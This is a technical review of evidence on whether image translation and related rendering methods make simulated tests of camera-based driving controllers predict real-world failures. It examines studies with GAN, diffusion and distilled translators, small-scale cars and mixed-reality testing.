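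The reference angle is a source of error. In the tests with the physical car, Autumn sometimes began to turn a few frames before the human driver did, which counted as a large error although the car was driving safely. An engineer can avoid this problem by comparing the controller's two outputs directly, as in the appearance swap. This is a form of metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes an image in a way that should not affect the correct answer and checks whether the output changes. According to *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025), the tool DeepRoad does this by using a GAN to change the weather and road texture.

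### Does translation hide faults?

Translation could make a network more accurate on simulator images by smoothing away the details that cause failures, which would not help testing. Amini and Nejati (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images*, looked for this effect in lane keeping and object detection. They compared CycleGAN with neural style transfer, which gives one image the textures and colours of another, and with SAEVAE, their own translator. All three brought the networks' accuracy on simulator images closer to their accuracy on the images that stood in for real ones, and SAEVAE brought it closest. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* notes that SAEVAE also trains and runs faster than CycleGAN.

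They found that translated images did not reveal fewer faults than the originals. To estimate the number of faults, they grouped the images on which a network failed into clusters of similar images and counted the clusters, a sensible way to avoid counting nearly identical frames as separate faults. But suppose a controller fails on shadows and tight bends before translation, and on tight bends and smeared lane lines afterwards. The count is two both times, although translation has removed one fault and created another. The result is evidence against a large overall loss of failures, but it cannot show that any given failure persisted.

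The data limit the conclusion further. The "real" images for lane keeping came from the Jungle track in the Udacity simulator, so that part of the study tested translation between two simulated styles. For object detection, the accuracy score was close to zero even on real images, so there were few correct detections for translation to preserve or destroy.

Amini and Nejati also found that translation increased the correlation between results from fixed-image tests and from tests in which the network drives. If that holds for real images, engineers could use fixed-image tests, which take fewer resources, to choose which scenes to test with the network driving.

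### Diffusion translators and newer networks

Both of Lambertenghi and Stocco's translators are GANs, and their lane-keeping network dates from 2016. Recent work on diffusion translators often hasn't tested whether a controller makes the same errors on matching real and translated frames. Samak and colleagues report a 40% reduction in average style difference and successful drives with their translator, but neither result provides that comparison. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* checks that the content of generated images is still valid and reports false positives as low as 3%, but a controller can still steer differently when shown a valid image. In their survey, Song and colleagues say that questions about how effective generative AI is for testing driving systems are largely unanswered.

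In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) built much of what a better comparison would need. They rebuilt recorded drives from two South Korean districts inside a digital twin, a simulator whose roads, buildings and terrain copy the real place. They located each drive using its satellite positioning data and replaced every recorded car, bus and truck with the most similar model in the simulator's library. They then moved the simulated sensors until the vehicles lined up with the recording. This produced about 30,000 moments, each seen by five cameras in both photographs and simulator frames.

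Their translator adds three ControlNet branches to a frozen diffusion model, one each for the rendered picture, the depth map and the segmentation map. The rendered picture shows what a building looks like, while the segmentation map shows only where it is. The rendered picture also includes any shadows the simulator draws on the road. During training, errors on vehicles are weighted more heavily, especially for distant vehicles, because small objects would otherwise contribute very little to the average error.

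Lim and colleagues used the translated images to train 3D object detectors, which estimate the position and size of each vehicle in space. One of them, DETR3D, reached 93% of the accuracy it achieved when trained on real images from the same districts, so the translated images must contain most of what a detector has to learn about vehicles. But a detector already trained on photographs might still miss different vehicles in the real and translated versions of a scene, because training can average out artifacts that would mislead a trained network on a single frame.

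The roughly 6,000 paired moments held out of training would allow a direct test. An engineer could run a trained detector on each photograph and on the translation of its simulated counterpart, then count the vehicles it misses in both, only in the photograph, or only in the translation. Some disagreements would still come from the reconstruction, since the nearest model in the library is not the same car as the one photographed. Running the detector on the untranslated simulator frames as well would help separate those disagreements from the ones the translator causes.

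## What happens when the translator runs inside the control loop?

The comparisons so far used images chosen in advance, so an error on one frame had no effect on the next. When the translator runs between the simulator and the controller, a lane line it smears can make the car steer differently, and it then has to translate a view from a place the car would not otherwise have reached.

### One step of the loop

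*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu, Stocco and Tonella, 2025) puts the translator inside the control loop. The simulator renders a frame, the translator restyles it, and a semantic validator passes it to the controller only if the road is still the same shape. The controller's command then moves the simulated car.

The controller receives only the translated frame, while the physics model uses only the simulator's own road and car. Baresi and colleagues see this as the main advantage over systems such as DriveGAN, in which a network also learns how the car moves and may produce crashes that could not happen. The simulator records exactly where the road's edge is at the bend, so the verdict doesn't depend on where the translator drew it.

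The validator compares the road in the two images using OC-TSS, here on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and rejects anything below 0.9. The researchers chose this threshold using 150 simulator images sorted by hand into straight roads, left turns and right turns. The validator is therefore good at catching a road that turns the wrong way, but it can't detect a missing shadow.

### Stopping the clock

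InstructPix2Pix took 0.89 seconds to translate each frame in this set-up. A car at 30 km/h travels about 7.4 metres in that time, so it could already be in the shadow while the controller is still steering from an image taken before it. Baresi and colleagues avoid this by pausing the simulator until the translated frame is ready. *Effects of Sim2Real Image Translation on Lane Keeping Assist System* (Pahk, Shim and colleagues, 2022) does the same with CARLA's synchronous mode, which waits for the next driving command before moving the car.

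Pausing the simulation removes the translator's delay from the test, but it also removes the controller's computing time, during which a real car would keep moving. Engineers who want to include the controller's delay have to add it back, for example by applying each command a tenth of a simulated second late. Pausing also doesn't work when the loop contains a moving vehicle or other equipment that has to run in real time.

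Translation makes the tests take longer. A run of 2,000 steps with the controller DAVE-2 took 15.7 minutes without translation. It took 53.2 minutes with inpainting, which redraws only the surroundings, and 74.1 minutes with inpainting followed by refinement, which redraws the whole picture while following an edge map. Instruction editing with InstructPix2Pix was the fastest method per image but had the longest runs, at 76.9 minutes. The validator rejected about 48% of its images, and each rejection meant another attempt. At that rate, a frame needs about 1.9 attempts on average (1/(1 − 0.48)).

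The validator rejected 12% of the refined images and fewer than 1% of the inpainted ones. The low rate for inpainting is weak evidence of quality, because inpainting copies the road's pixels from the original frame and the validator checks only the road.

### Fast copies of slow models

Pausing does not remove the flicker that comes from translating each frame separately. Baresi and colleagues address both speed and flicker with knowledge distillation, in which a small, fast network (the student) learns to copy a large, slow one. They trained 27 CycleGANs as students, one for each combination of nine conditions, such as night, and three diffusion strategies. Each student learned from 2,000 pairs of images, each pair containing a simulator frame and its diffusion version.

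A student model took 12.3 milliseconds per frame, and a test run took 16.0 minutes, about 2% longer than without translation. The increase was small partly because each simulation step already took 471 milliseconds without translation, mostly for logging and communication between programs. In a simulator that takes 50 milliseconds per step, the same model would add about 25% to the time per step.

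The 2% also excludes training. Training all 36 students, nine of them for CARLA, took more than 150 hours of graphics-card time, or over four hours each. Making 2,000 refined images takes another 1.2 hours. A student saves 58 minutes per run compared with the refinement model, so it takes about six runs to recover the preparation time, and each student in the main experiment drove only four.

Steadier images are therefore an equally important reason to use a student. The student adds no random noise, so it usually gives similar outputs for similar frames, though the one-pixel shifts that VR-Goggles was designed to handle can still disturb it. Baresi and colleagues did not measure flicker directly.

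Distillation brings two new problems. The inpainting model leaves the road's pixels untouched, but its student redraws the whole frame and may change the road. Rejected frames are also harder to handle. The engineer can rerun a diffusion model with new noise, but the student would return the same image. Reusing the previous translated frame would leave the controller steering by an old view, and passing on the raw simulator frame would cause a sudden change of style. It is safer to count the rejected frames and discard any run in which several occur close together, particularly near the bend.

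### How errors build up

A simple model shows how much more harm a steady translation error does than a single bad frame. Let e_t be the car's distance from its proper line at frame t, k the share of that distance that the controller corrects per frame, and d_t the sideways shift caused by a translation error. Then

$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t + d_t$$

If a single bad frame shifts the car by d, and the controller corrects a fraction k of the distance at each step, the remaining shift is multiplied by 1 − k every step. If the same error occurs on every frame, the car settles at a distance of d/k from its line. With a shift of 2 cm per frame and a 5% correction, that distance is 0.4 m. With a 1% correction, the distance approaches 2 m, and the car exceeds the 1.5 m limit on the way.

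The translator can also weaken the controller's steering correction. Its training images usually come from ordinary driving, with the car near the middle of the lane. If it redraws an off-centre view as a centred one, as Wayve's translator did in one example, the controller detects no error to correct. In the model, k falls to zero and the car is more than 1.5 m off centre after 75 frames.

*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a similar build-up of errors for UniAD, a driving network. UniAD's prediction errors were much larger when it drove than when it processed recordings, because small early errors led it to unfamiliar views. Planning more often did not necessarily help.

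The best evidence that image errors alone can change a test's verdict comes from a different rendering technique, 3D Gaussian splatting. In *RECAST*, Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) used it to rebuild nine recorded street scenes and let a planning network drive through them. In every scene, another car cut in, approached or stood in the way. The original reconstruction had gaps and distortions on the sides of that car that the recording had not captured, and 12 of 54 runs ended without a collision. When the researchers gave the car a complete body, 34 did. The planner, the other car's planned movements and the boxes used to detect collisions stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues conclude that rendering errors make it hard to blame the planner for a crash. They had no real drives of these encounters, so the experiment does not show which verdicts were right.

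### Six hundred failures

Baresi and colleagues used their student models to test four lane-keeping controllers on a track in the Udacity simulator. Three were convolutional networks (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch), which process small patches of an image and combine the results. The fourth was a vision transformer, which relates all parts of the image to one another. Each controller drove 2,000 steps with each student model, for a total of 108 runs.

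The students changed the weather, season, time of day or place. The researchers chose three conditions close to the controllers' training images (sunny, summer and afternoon), three further away (autumn, desert and winter) and three very different ones (dust storm, forest and night). They counted a failure whenever the car left its lane or hit something. The table shows each controller's total failures.

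| Controller | Instruction editing | Inpainting | Inpainting with refinement | Simulator's own conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 107 | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| Chauffeur | 104 | 11 | 14 | 11 |
| Epoch | 151 | 41 | 28 | 5 |
| Vision transformer | 49 | 33 | 46 | 8 |
| Total | 411 | 97 | 92 | 31 |

The three strategies produced 600 failures, compared with 31 under the simulator's built-in weather and lighting, which the researchers describe as 20 times more. They don't say how many runs produced the 31, so the difference per run may be smaller. The totals also count incidents rather than separate faults. DAVE-2 failed 74 times across 33 of the track's 40 sectors with instruction editing in the three most unfamiliar conditions. A general weakness on unfamiliar images could explain most of those failures.

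The results show that a controller can drive well with one look and leave the same road with another. They do not show that it would fail in a real forest or dust storm, because there were no real drives for comparison. They also don't isolate the effect of more realistic frames, since each student model changed the scene as well as the style. The researchers looked for new failures and did not check whether known ones persisted. To test the bend, an engineer would have to train a student that keeps the sunny weather and the shadow and changes only the rendering.

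### Defects or artifacts?

Instruction editing caused more than two-thirds of the failures, yet human raters found its images the least realistic. Baresi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Unrealistic images may mislead the controllers even when the road has the right shape, in which case some failures are artifacts of translation. The images are also less like the controllers' training data, so the failures may show that the controllers really cannot cope with new conditions.

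The researchers measured this unfamiliarity with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. It was trained on the controllers' training images, so a larger error in rebuilding a new image means that the image is less familiar. The next table lists these errors alongside the failures in the nearest and furthest conditions. Each row covers 12 runs.

| Strategy and conditions | Reconstruction error | Failures |
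|---|---|---|
| Inpainting, nearest | 0.067 | 12 |
| Refinement, nearest | 0.070 | 22 |
| Instruction editing, nearest | 0.074 | 35 |
| Inpainting, furthest | 0.078 | 61 |
| Refinement, furthest | 0.082 | 50 |
| Instruction editing, furthest | 0.218 | 252 |

Failures rise almost steadily as images become less familiar, whichever strategy produced them. Instruction editing may therefore expose more failures mainly because its images are less familiar. However, unfamiliarity does not distinguish controller defects from failures caused by image artifacts, because an autoencoder reconstructs both a realistic dust storm and smeared asphalt poorly.

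Under instruction editing, the convolutional controllers steered more smoothly than usual, with steering jerk at 0.41 to 0.85 of the normal level. Flicker should have made their steering more erratic, so it probably did not cause most of their failures. The transformer's jerk rose to between 1.3 and 3.4 times normal, so flicker may have contributed to its failures.

Retraining offers some support for the view that the translated images expose real weaknesses in the controllers. When the researchers trained the controllers further on a mixture of original and translated images, failures in the simulator's own weather and lighting fell by 35% on average, so what the controllers learned was useful outside the translated images. But there were only 31 such failures before retraining, and the researchers report no comparison with controllers given the same extra training on original images alone.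 The improvement also doesn't rule out failures caused by translation artifacts, because images that contain artifacts can still be useful for training.

### What the validator lets through

To check the validator, Baresi and colleagues showed people 108 pairs of original and translated images and asked whether the road had the same shape and direction in both. The validator had accepted half of the pairs and rejected the rest. At least two-thirds of the participants agreed on 87 of the pairs.

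| | People judged the road unchanged | People judged the road changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator accepted | 48 | 3 | 51 |
| Validator rejected | 16 | 20 | 36 |

The researchers report that the validator accepted invalid images in 3 of the 87 pairs, an error rate of 3%. But the controller never receives rejected images, so the more useful figure is 3 of the 51 accepted pairs, or about 6%. The 3% also depends on how many rejected pairs the researchers chose to show people. If they had shown only accepted pairs, the rate would have been about 6%.

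With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 16%. The participants also disagreed on three of the 54 accepted pairs. If the road had changed in all three, the rate would be 11%.

At a rate of 6%, a run of 2,000 frames contains about 120 in which the road has the wrong shape. If they are spread evenly, one frame in 17 is wrong, and a working controller can correct for it. But neighbouring frames look alike, so a translator that distorts the road in one is likely to distort it in the next. At 20 frames per second, 120 consecutive bad frames last six seconds, which at 30 km/h is long enough for a steady steering error of 2.5° to take a car out of its lane.

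The validator also wrongly rejected 16 images. Such errors mostly waste time with a diffusion model, but with a student model they could needlessly interrupt a run.

The 6% does not apply directly to the 108 test runs, because people judged the diffusion models' images, while the controllers drove on the student models' output. A student may leave out rare mistakes that don't fit the pattern of its training images, but it can also distort a road that inpainting had left untouched. An engineer should therefore repeat the human check on the student's frames from the stretch of road where the car failed.

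### Red lights in CARLA

Baresi and colleagues also tried the method on InterFuser, a driving system that uses three cameras and a laser scanner. They ran ten scenarios in one of CARLA's towns, with traffic, pedestrians and traffic lights. InterFuser had no collisions or traffic violations with the original simulator frames, but with translated frames it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles.

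The student models took 82 milliseconds to translate three larger images, which lengthened a run by 20%, from 16.6 to 19.9 minutes. With the diffusion models, a run took between 2.5 and almost 8 hours.

The red-light violations need particular caution because the student could turn a small red light grey or green and still pass the validator's check. The diffusion step preserved the pixels of vehicles, pedestrians, signs and traffic lights, but the student redraws the whole frame. The validator checked each class separately, but the "traffic light" label does not include the light's colour. To rule out such a change, an engineer could compare the colour of the light in the original and translated frames for each of the 25 violations.

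The translated tests probably also involved more driving, which may explain some of the extra violations. If every scenario ran once per condition, there were 90 translated runs and ten original ones.

### When only the rendering changes

The experiment by Pahk and colleagues addresses the question about the bend more directly, because their translator changed how realistic the images looked without changing the weather or place. They copied a South Korean test track into CARLA and translated the simulator's frames with DCLGAN, a method related to CUT that learns to translate in both directions. Their lane-keeping system uses a neural network to find the lane lines and ordinary software to steer by them.

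At first the translator distorted the lane lines badly enough to affect steering. The researchers trained four versions, each with a different weight on the loss that ties the output to the input, and kept the one whose edges best matched the original frames. The lane-finding network was 82.9% accurate on raw frames, 84.9% on frames translated by that version, and 89.7% on real images.

The car completed every lap with translated frames but failed two laps with raw ones. (The paper gives the success rate without translation as both 71.4% and 80%.) With translated frames, it also stayed closer to the lane centre on sharp bends, but there was little difference on gentle ones. From ten starting positions up to 1.5 m off-centre, it returned to its lane seven times with translated frames, according to the results table, and four times with raw frames.

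They conclude that translation made the driving more realistic, but they measured how closely the car followed the lane centre, not the real car's path. If the real car runs wide on a sharp bend, a simulated car that stays in the middle when given translated images gives false confidence. The translator also made faint, broken lane lines clearer, to match the track's clean markings. If worn paint causes a controller to fail, the same translator could hide the failure by removing the wear from the images.

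In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison with a real car, although they used Gaussian splatting instead of a translator. They drove a car with DAVE-2 along a 450-metre residential street in Munich and rebuilt the street in CARLA. With raw CARLA frames, DAVE-2 failed all three runs about a fifth of the way along. With frames rendered from photographs of the street, it completed all three, as the real car had.

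On that street, the failures in raw CARLA were false alarms, and changing only the images removed them. The new runs still differed from the real ones, with about two-thirds of the recorded positions outside the corridor that Jannussi and colleagues used to compare paths. The method also needs photographs of the street under test, so it can't check a bend that exists only in the simulator. Three runs per condition on one street are too few to show how often such false alarms occur.

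### Video models in the loop

Most video translators still work on recordings. *RealMaster* (2026) turned recorded CARLA drives into realistic video without training on CARLA, and *LLM-based Realistic Safety-Critical Driving Video Generation* (2025) used Cosmos-Transfer1 to restyle simulated crashes. In both cases, the car's path is fixed before translation, as it is in translated replay. *NeuralSRender* (2026) translates simulator video using G-buffers, but its stated purpose is to generate data for driving models.

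*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a video model that runs in a closed loop. A separate simulator tracks the car and the traffic. At each step, the video model receives a drawing of the lane lines, signs and boxes around vehicles, along with a text prompt and its memory of earlier frames. On one Nvidia GB300 processor, it produces 68 frames per second for a single camera, which is faster than real time.

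The model generates frames in blocks of eight for one camera or 16 for several, which is about a quarter or half of a second at 30 frames per second. The simulator has to supply the car's path for the whole block before the model generates it, so the controller must commit to that path without new images. At 30 km/h, the car travels 2.2 metres during the shorter block and 4.4 metres during the longer one. This suits controllers that plan a path several seconds ahead. A lane-keeping network that chooses one steering angle per frame would have to hold each angle for the whole block, which could make it run wide at the bend even with perfect images.

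A video model's memory of earlier frames reduces flicker, but it also gives errors another way to build up. A CycleGAN student translates each frame from a fresh rendering, so a mistake can affect later frames only by changing where the car goes. In a video model, a mistake can also enter the memory and affect the next frames directly. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* limits this drift through its training method and by always keeping the first frame in memory.

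A more basic obstacle for the bend is that the drawing of lanes and boxes contains no shadows, so the model would have to invent one. Another version of the model is closer to what the engineer needs, because it starts from a rendered frame, removes blur and fills in missing patches. But it was trained to repair flaws in scenes reconstructed from recordings, and a game engine's hard shadow edge is a different kind of flaw.

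Other recent systems also leave the appearance question unresolved. *ZYT-World* (2026) checks its generated video for steady motion and correctly placed objects, but states that these scores can't replace closed-loop tests of the driving system. *FlowSim* (2026) predicts the driving network's internal features instead of images, which takes 0.04 to 0.06 seconds per step. This avoids rendering, but leaves engineers no frame in which to check whether the shadow is still there.

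## Do failures found in simulation recur on real vehicles?

Repeating a test with a real vehicle is the most direct way to find out whether a simulated failure is a false alarm. A failed test can wreck the car, so much of the evidence comes from model cars small enough to crash safely. The two small-car experiments described here show how well raw simulation predicts a real car's failures. No controller in them drove on translated frames, so their results are a baseline that a translator would have to improve on.

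### A small car and its digital copy

Stocco and colleagues ran tests on a Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale radio-controlled car, and repeated them in a simulator. The real track was 11 metres long and 52 cm wide. The researchers imported a photograph of it into the simulator to match its shape and colours, and gave the simulated camera the same height, field of view and frame rate as the real one. They tested three lane-keeping controllers, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. Each drove 50 laps in each environment without leaving the track, so the researchers had to disturb the images to make it fail.

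The researchers disturbed the camera images in two ways. They applied 19 kinds of image corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, at five strengths each. They also used adversarial perturbations, which are patterns calculated from a particular network to push its steering to one side, and added the same pattern to each frame. Each controller drove one lap in each environment with each disturbance, for a total of 642 laps, 570 with corruptions and 72 with adversarial patterns.

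Stocco and colleagues report that nearly 60% of the results carried over from simulation to the real car, with matches in 165 of 285 corruption tests and 20 of 36 adversarial tests. They scored the severity of each lap's outcome from 0 to 15, based on whether the car stayed on the track, left it and returned, or left it and could not return, and on which fifth of the track any failure happened in.

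A match means that both laps had the same severity score. The 60% is not the share of simulated failures that recurred, because it includes pairs of successful laps and excludes pairs of failures that happened under the same corruption but in different parts of the track.

The paper's other results allow an estimate of that share for the corruptions. (They disagree slightly about how many simulated laps succeeded, so the numbers may be off by one or two.)

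| | Real car completed the lap | Real car failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car completed the lap | 61 | 25 | 86 |
| Simulated car failed | 18 | 179 | 197 |

About 91% of the simulated failures recurred in some form. Of the 165 matches, 61 were shared successes, which leaves about 104 failures of the same kind in the same part of the track, or 53% of the simulated failures. This is the study's closest measure of failure preservation, although two cars can leave the track at the same place for different reasons.

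The real car failed 72% of all its corruption laps, so about 72% of the simulator's failures would have appeared to recur even if they had been unrelated to the real ones. This makes the 91% less impressive. The first row of the table is more worrying for anyone who relies on a pass in simulation, because 29% of the laps that succeeded there failed on the real car.

### Which failures changed

The results differed by type of corruption. The next table adds up the three controllers' laps.

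| Corruption | Laps in each environment | Failures, simulated | Failures, real | Could not return, simulated | Could not return, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 | 39 | 41 |
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 | 36 | 57 |
| Weather | 60 | 56 | 53 | 50 | 49 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 27 | 38 | 21 | 36 |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 285 | 197 | 206 | 152 | 191 |

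Stocco and colleagues conclude that corruptions cause more failures, and more severe ones, on the real car. The evidence for greater severity is stronger, because failures rose by only nine while the number of times the car could not return to the track rose by 39. Average severity rose by 37% for DAVE-2 and 29% for Chauffeur, but by only 2% for Epoch.

Blur and changes in lighting account for nearly all of the difference. The lighting result is relevant to the bend because it suggests that a simulator can underestimate how badly a controller copes with altered brightness and contrast. However, these corruptions change the whole frame, whereas a shadow darkens one part of it and adds an edge.

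Adversarial patterns, by contrast, caused fewer failures on the real car, 22 compared with 32 in simulation, and no pattern did more harm on the real car than in simulation. Chauffeur failed eight of its 12 simulated laps but completed all 12 real ones. The researchers think noise and variation in real images disrupt a pattern tuned to a simulator's clean, predictable pixels, and translating the frames may disrupt it too.

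They suggest that engineers can therefore test against adversarial patterns in simulation alone. This would be cautious if simulation always exaggerated the danger, because a controller that passed in simulation would then also pass on the road. But the controllers passed only four of the simulated adversarial tests, and Chauffeur accounted for all four, so there is little evidence about how far to trust a pass in simulation.

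### Two networks for every controller

The comparison has a serious weakness because each controller was two separate networks. Stocco and colleagues trained one on simulator images and the other on photographs, and used each only in its own environment. This let the controllers drive well in both places, but if one network failed in simulation and the other succeeded on the real track, the second may not have had the first one's flaw.

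The adversarial results are especially hard to interpret. Each pattern depends on the network it attacks, so the real car probably faced different patterns as well as a different environment. Because each test was a single lap, the study also doesn't show how often repeating a test with the same network would have given a different result.

An engineer investigating the bend cannot tell from these match rates whether their one network will fail on a real road, but another part of the study could help them decide which tests to repeat on a real car. The researchers measured each network's uncertainty by running it 64 times on the same simulated frame, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and calculating how much the steering angles varied. They then asked what would have happened if they had repeated only the passed tests with above-median uncertainty.

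This would have cut the real laps from 86 to 42 and still found 21 of the 25 failures that simulation had missed. The paper puts the four failures this missed at 5%, which is their share of all 86 tests. They are 16% of the 25 failures.

### What the position estimator shows about CycleGAN

In undisturbed laps, the real and simulated cars took different paths, even though the distributions of their steering angles were statistically indistinguishable for all three controllers. The real car turned more sharply and corrected its steering more often. Comparing steering angles alone would have hidden these differences, which the researchers could see only because of their position estimator, the network trained on CycleGAN's translations of simulator frames and the positions recorded for them.

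The training set for CycleGAN contained 5,361 simulator frames and 6,639 photographs, all unpaired. The estimator's training frames came from driving the simulated car along five fixed lines, ranging from one edge of the track to the other.

To test this estimator, the researchers placed the real car by hand on the same five lines and took 6,638 photographs. The average error was 2.3 cm, or 4% of the track's width, and ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 cm across the lines. If CycleGAN had shifted the edges of the track sideways, the estimator would have learned the wrong distances and made larger errors on the photographs. The result is therefore good evidence that the translated frames preserved the car's position across the track.

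The estimator's accuracy on images translated by CycleGAN is not evidence that the translations preserved failures. The estimator does not need to use details that don't help it locate the car, so it could be just as accurate if CycleGAN had erased every shadow. A lane-keeping network might react strongly to details that the estimator does not use. The photographs also came from a car that the researchers had placed on an undisturbed track, so the estimator's errors may be larger when the car is moving.

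### The same network in four kinds of test

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoided the problem of separate networks. They trained DAVE-2 once, on photographs, and used it in every test. They drove another small car based on the Donkey Car and compared four ways of testing it:

| Test | Camera images | Vehicle |
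|---|---|---|
| Software only | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop | Simulated | Real |
| Mixed reality | Real, with simulated obstacles added | Real |
| Real | Real | Real |

In the two combined tests, infrared cameras tracked the real car's position to within a millimetre, and the simulator rendered the view from that position. In the vehicle-in-the-loop test, the car drove across a real floor while DAVE-2 received only simulated images.

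The researchers also tested a modular system, which detects obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them with ordinary software. Both systems drove an easy course with obstacles on the straights and a hard one with an obstacle on a turn and another just after it. A third course was in a different room, with a new floor colour, thinner lane markings and no centre line. The table gives the number of failed runs, in which the car left the lane or hit an obstacle.

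| System and course | Software only | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| DAVE-2, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| DAVE-2, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

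None of the five failures found in software-only testing recurred on the real car. DAVE-2 had all of them on the hard course, which it completed every time in reality. The real car failed seven times on other combinations of system and course, and software-only testing missed all seven.

This is very different from the first Donkey Car study, where most simulated failures recurred in some form. One likely reason is that the earlier study applied the same, often severe, corruptions in both environments. Its networks had also trained on images from the environment they drove in, while this DAVE-2 had trained only on photographs, which differ from the simulator's images.

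DAVE-2's results on the hard course are the closest to the question about the bend. The network still failed every run when a real car replaced the simulated one, but it completed every run when it received real camera images with simulated obstacles. The same real car drove in both cases, so the images must have caused the failures. The simulated look of the obstacles was not enough to cause them on its own, because the obstacles were also simulated in the successful runs.

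The simulated car's movement was also inaccurate. In separate tests with identical commands, it travelled 30% further than the real car and turned left with a radius of about 1 metre, compared with the real car's 1.8 metres. Using a real car largely removed these errors, yet DAVE-2 still failed the hard course. On another course, a left-turn error this large could well determine whether a controller passes or fails.

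In the new room, DAVE-2 left the real track in all three runs, after completing 37% of it on average, but had no trouble on the simulated track. The researchers suspect that simulation missed these failures because the simulator's visuals stayed the same and so didn't reflect the difference between the rooms.

The modular system's failures, by contrast, came from errors in the depth sensor, since the real car completed all eight runs on the hard course when Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. Translating camera images could not have revealed these failures.

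The vehicle-in-the-loop tests produced a collision and a lane departure, as in reality, but the car hit a different obstacle and left its lane in a different place. In mixed reality, the collisions happened at the same spot as in the real runs, and the lane departures differed slightly in time and position.

The number of runs is small. If the test method made no difference, all five of DAVE-2's failures on the hard course would fall on one side of the comparison by chance about once in 126 cases. The same probability is one in ten for the three failures in the new room and one in 13 for the modular system's four. The evidence for the false alarm on the hard course is therefore stronger than the evidence for either case of false confidence, but it comes from one network on one course.

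Mixed reality produced as many failures as real-world testing on every course, partly because most of each image came directly from the real camera. Mixed reality requires a real vehicle and a suitable place to drive it. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest using it to replay critical cases found in simulation.

An engineer could find a real bend similar to the simulated one and draw the shadow into the camera's frames. The shadow's edge would still be artificial against the real asphalt, and the shadow might cross the lane line in slightly the wrong place. When the researchers drew simulated lane lines into camera frames, the lines were off by an average of one to 17 pixels, depending on the car's position and direction.

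The researchers did not try image translation as a fifth method. They consider it promising, but say it introduces artifacts, slows tests and does not correct errors in vehicle movement.

### A reconstruction of a real street

The Munich experiment by Jannussi and colleagues, which they call a preliminary validation, used a full-sized car, a modified Volkswagen Passat. DAVE-2 failed all three runs with raw CARLA frames, driving the simulated car off the road twice and into a parked car once. It did not fail on the real street or with frames rendered from a reconstruction of that street. The street had three bends and no lane markings, and parked cars narrowed it in places. DAVE-2 steered while a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h.

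Jannussi and colleagues reconstructed the street from photographs and rendered it from the simulated camera's position, whereas a translator would have started from the simulator's frames. The trees and parked cars in their renderings were therefore copies of those the real camera had recorded. The raw CARLA frames showed CARLA's own vehicle models on a road built from map data. Because the two sets of frames differed in content as well as style, the experiment does not show that restyling the CARLA frames would have been enough.

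The test had the same pass-or-fail result in the reconstruction as on the real street, but the car drove differently. In the reconstruction, 67% of its recorded positions lay outside the corridor around the real path, and these were about half a metre out on average. On a narrower street, an extra half-metre could turn a pass into a failure. The car's steering also changed more slowly, by 0.87 radians per second on average compared with 1.17 in reality.

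The real car never failed, so the experiment could show whether the simulation produced false alarms, but not whether it missed real failures. A rendering method that hid a weakness in the controller would have achieved the same perfect score. To test for missed failures, the researchers would need a street where the real car fails. The reconstruction might be least reliable there, because a failing car leaves the path from which the photographs were taken. In their survey of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues warn more generally that a learned simulator that matches recorded views well may not do so once the vehicle leaves the recorded route.

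### How often researchers check against reality

The survey also shows that many studies don't compare the outcomes of simulated and real tests. Of the 235 studies, 179 propose a way to reduce the reality gap, and 99 of those (55%) include a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality. Such comparisons were more common in studies that also measured the gap (54 of 76) than in those that only tried to reduce it (45 of 103). Of those 103 studies, 15 had no substantive evaluation.

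A matched comparison may involve no driving, only a simulated image and a photograph. To judge whether a controller behaves the same way in reality as in simulation, researchers need a reference in which the road, the sensing and the control are all real. Only 55 of the 235 studies had such a reference, and 50 of those included experiments with physical vehicles or hardware. Collision rates are reported in 26 studies, and pass/fail or disengagement rates in eight, including the first Donkey Car study. Some of those rates may come from simulation alone.

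Image translation is a small part of this literature. The survey counts 12 studies that use GANs to generate or translate sensor data or scenes, and 14 that use diffusion models. The GAN studies mainly alter camera images for perception tasks such as object detection, while some of the diffusion studies generate traffic instead of images. The survey cites Lambertenghi and Stocco's study, which compared networks on fixed images, as an example of work that compares a controller's behaviour on real, simulated and translated images.

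The survey counts an image as synthetic even if the model that generated it was trained on real photographs. By that definition, a closed-loop run on translated frames is still a simulated test, however realistic the frames look.

These counts show what researchers have published, not how well the methods work. The survey covers only peer-reviewed papers in one database, and its three reviewers divided most of the screening instead of checking each paper twice.

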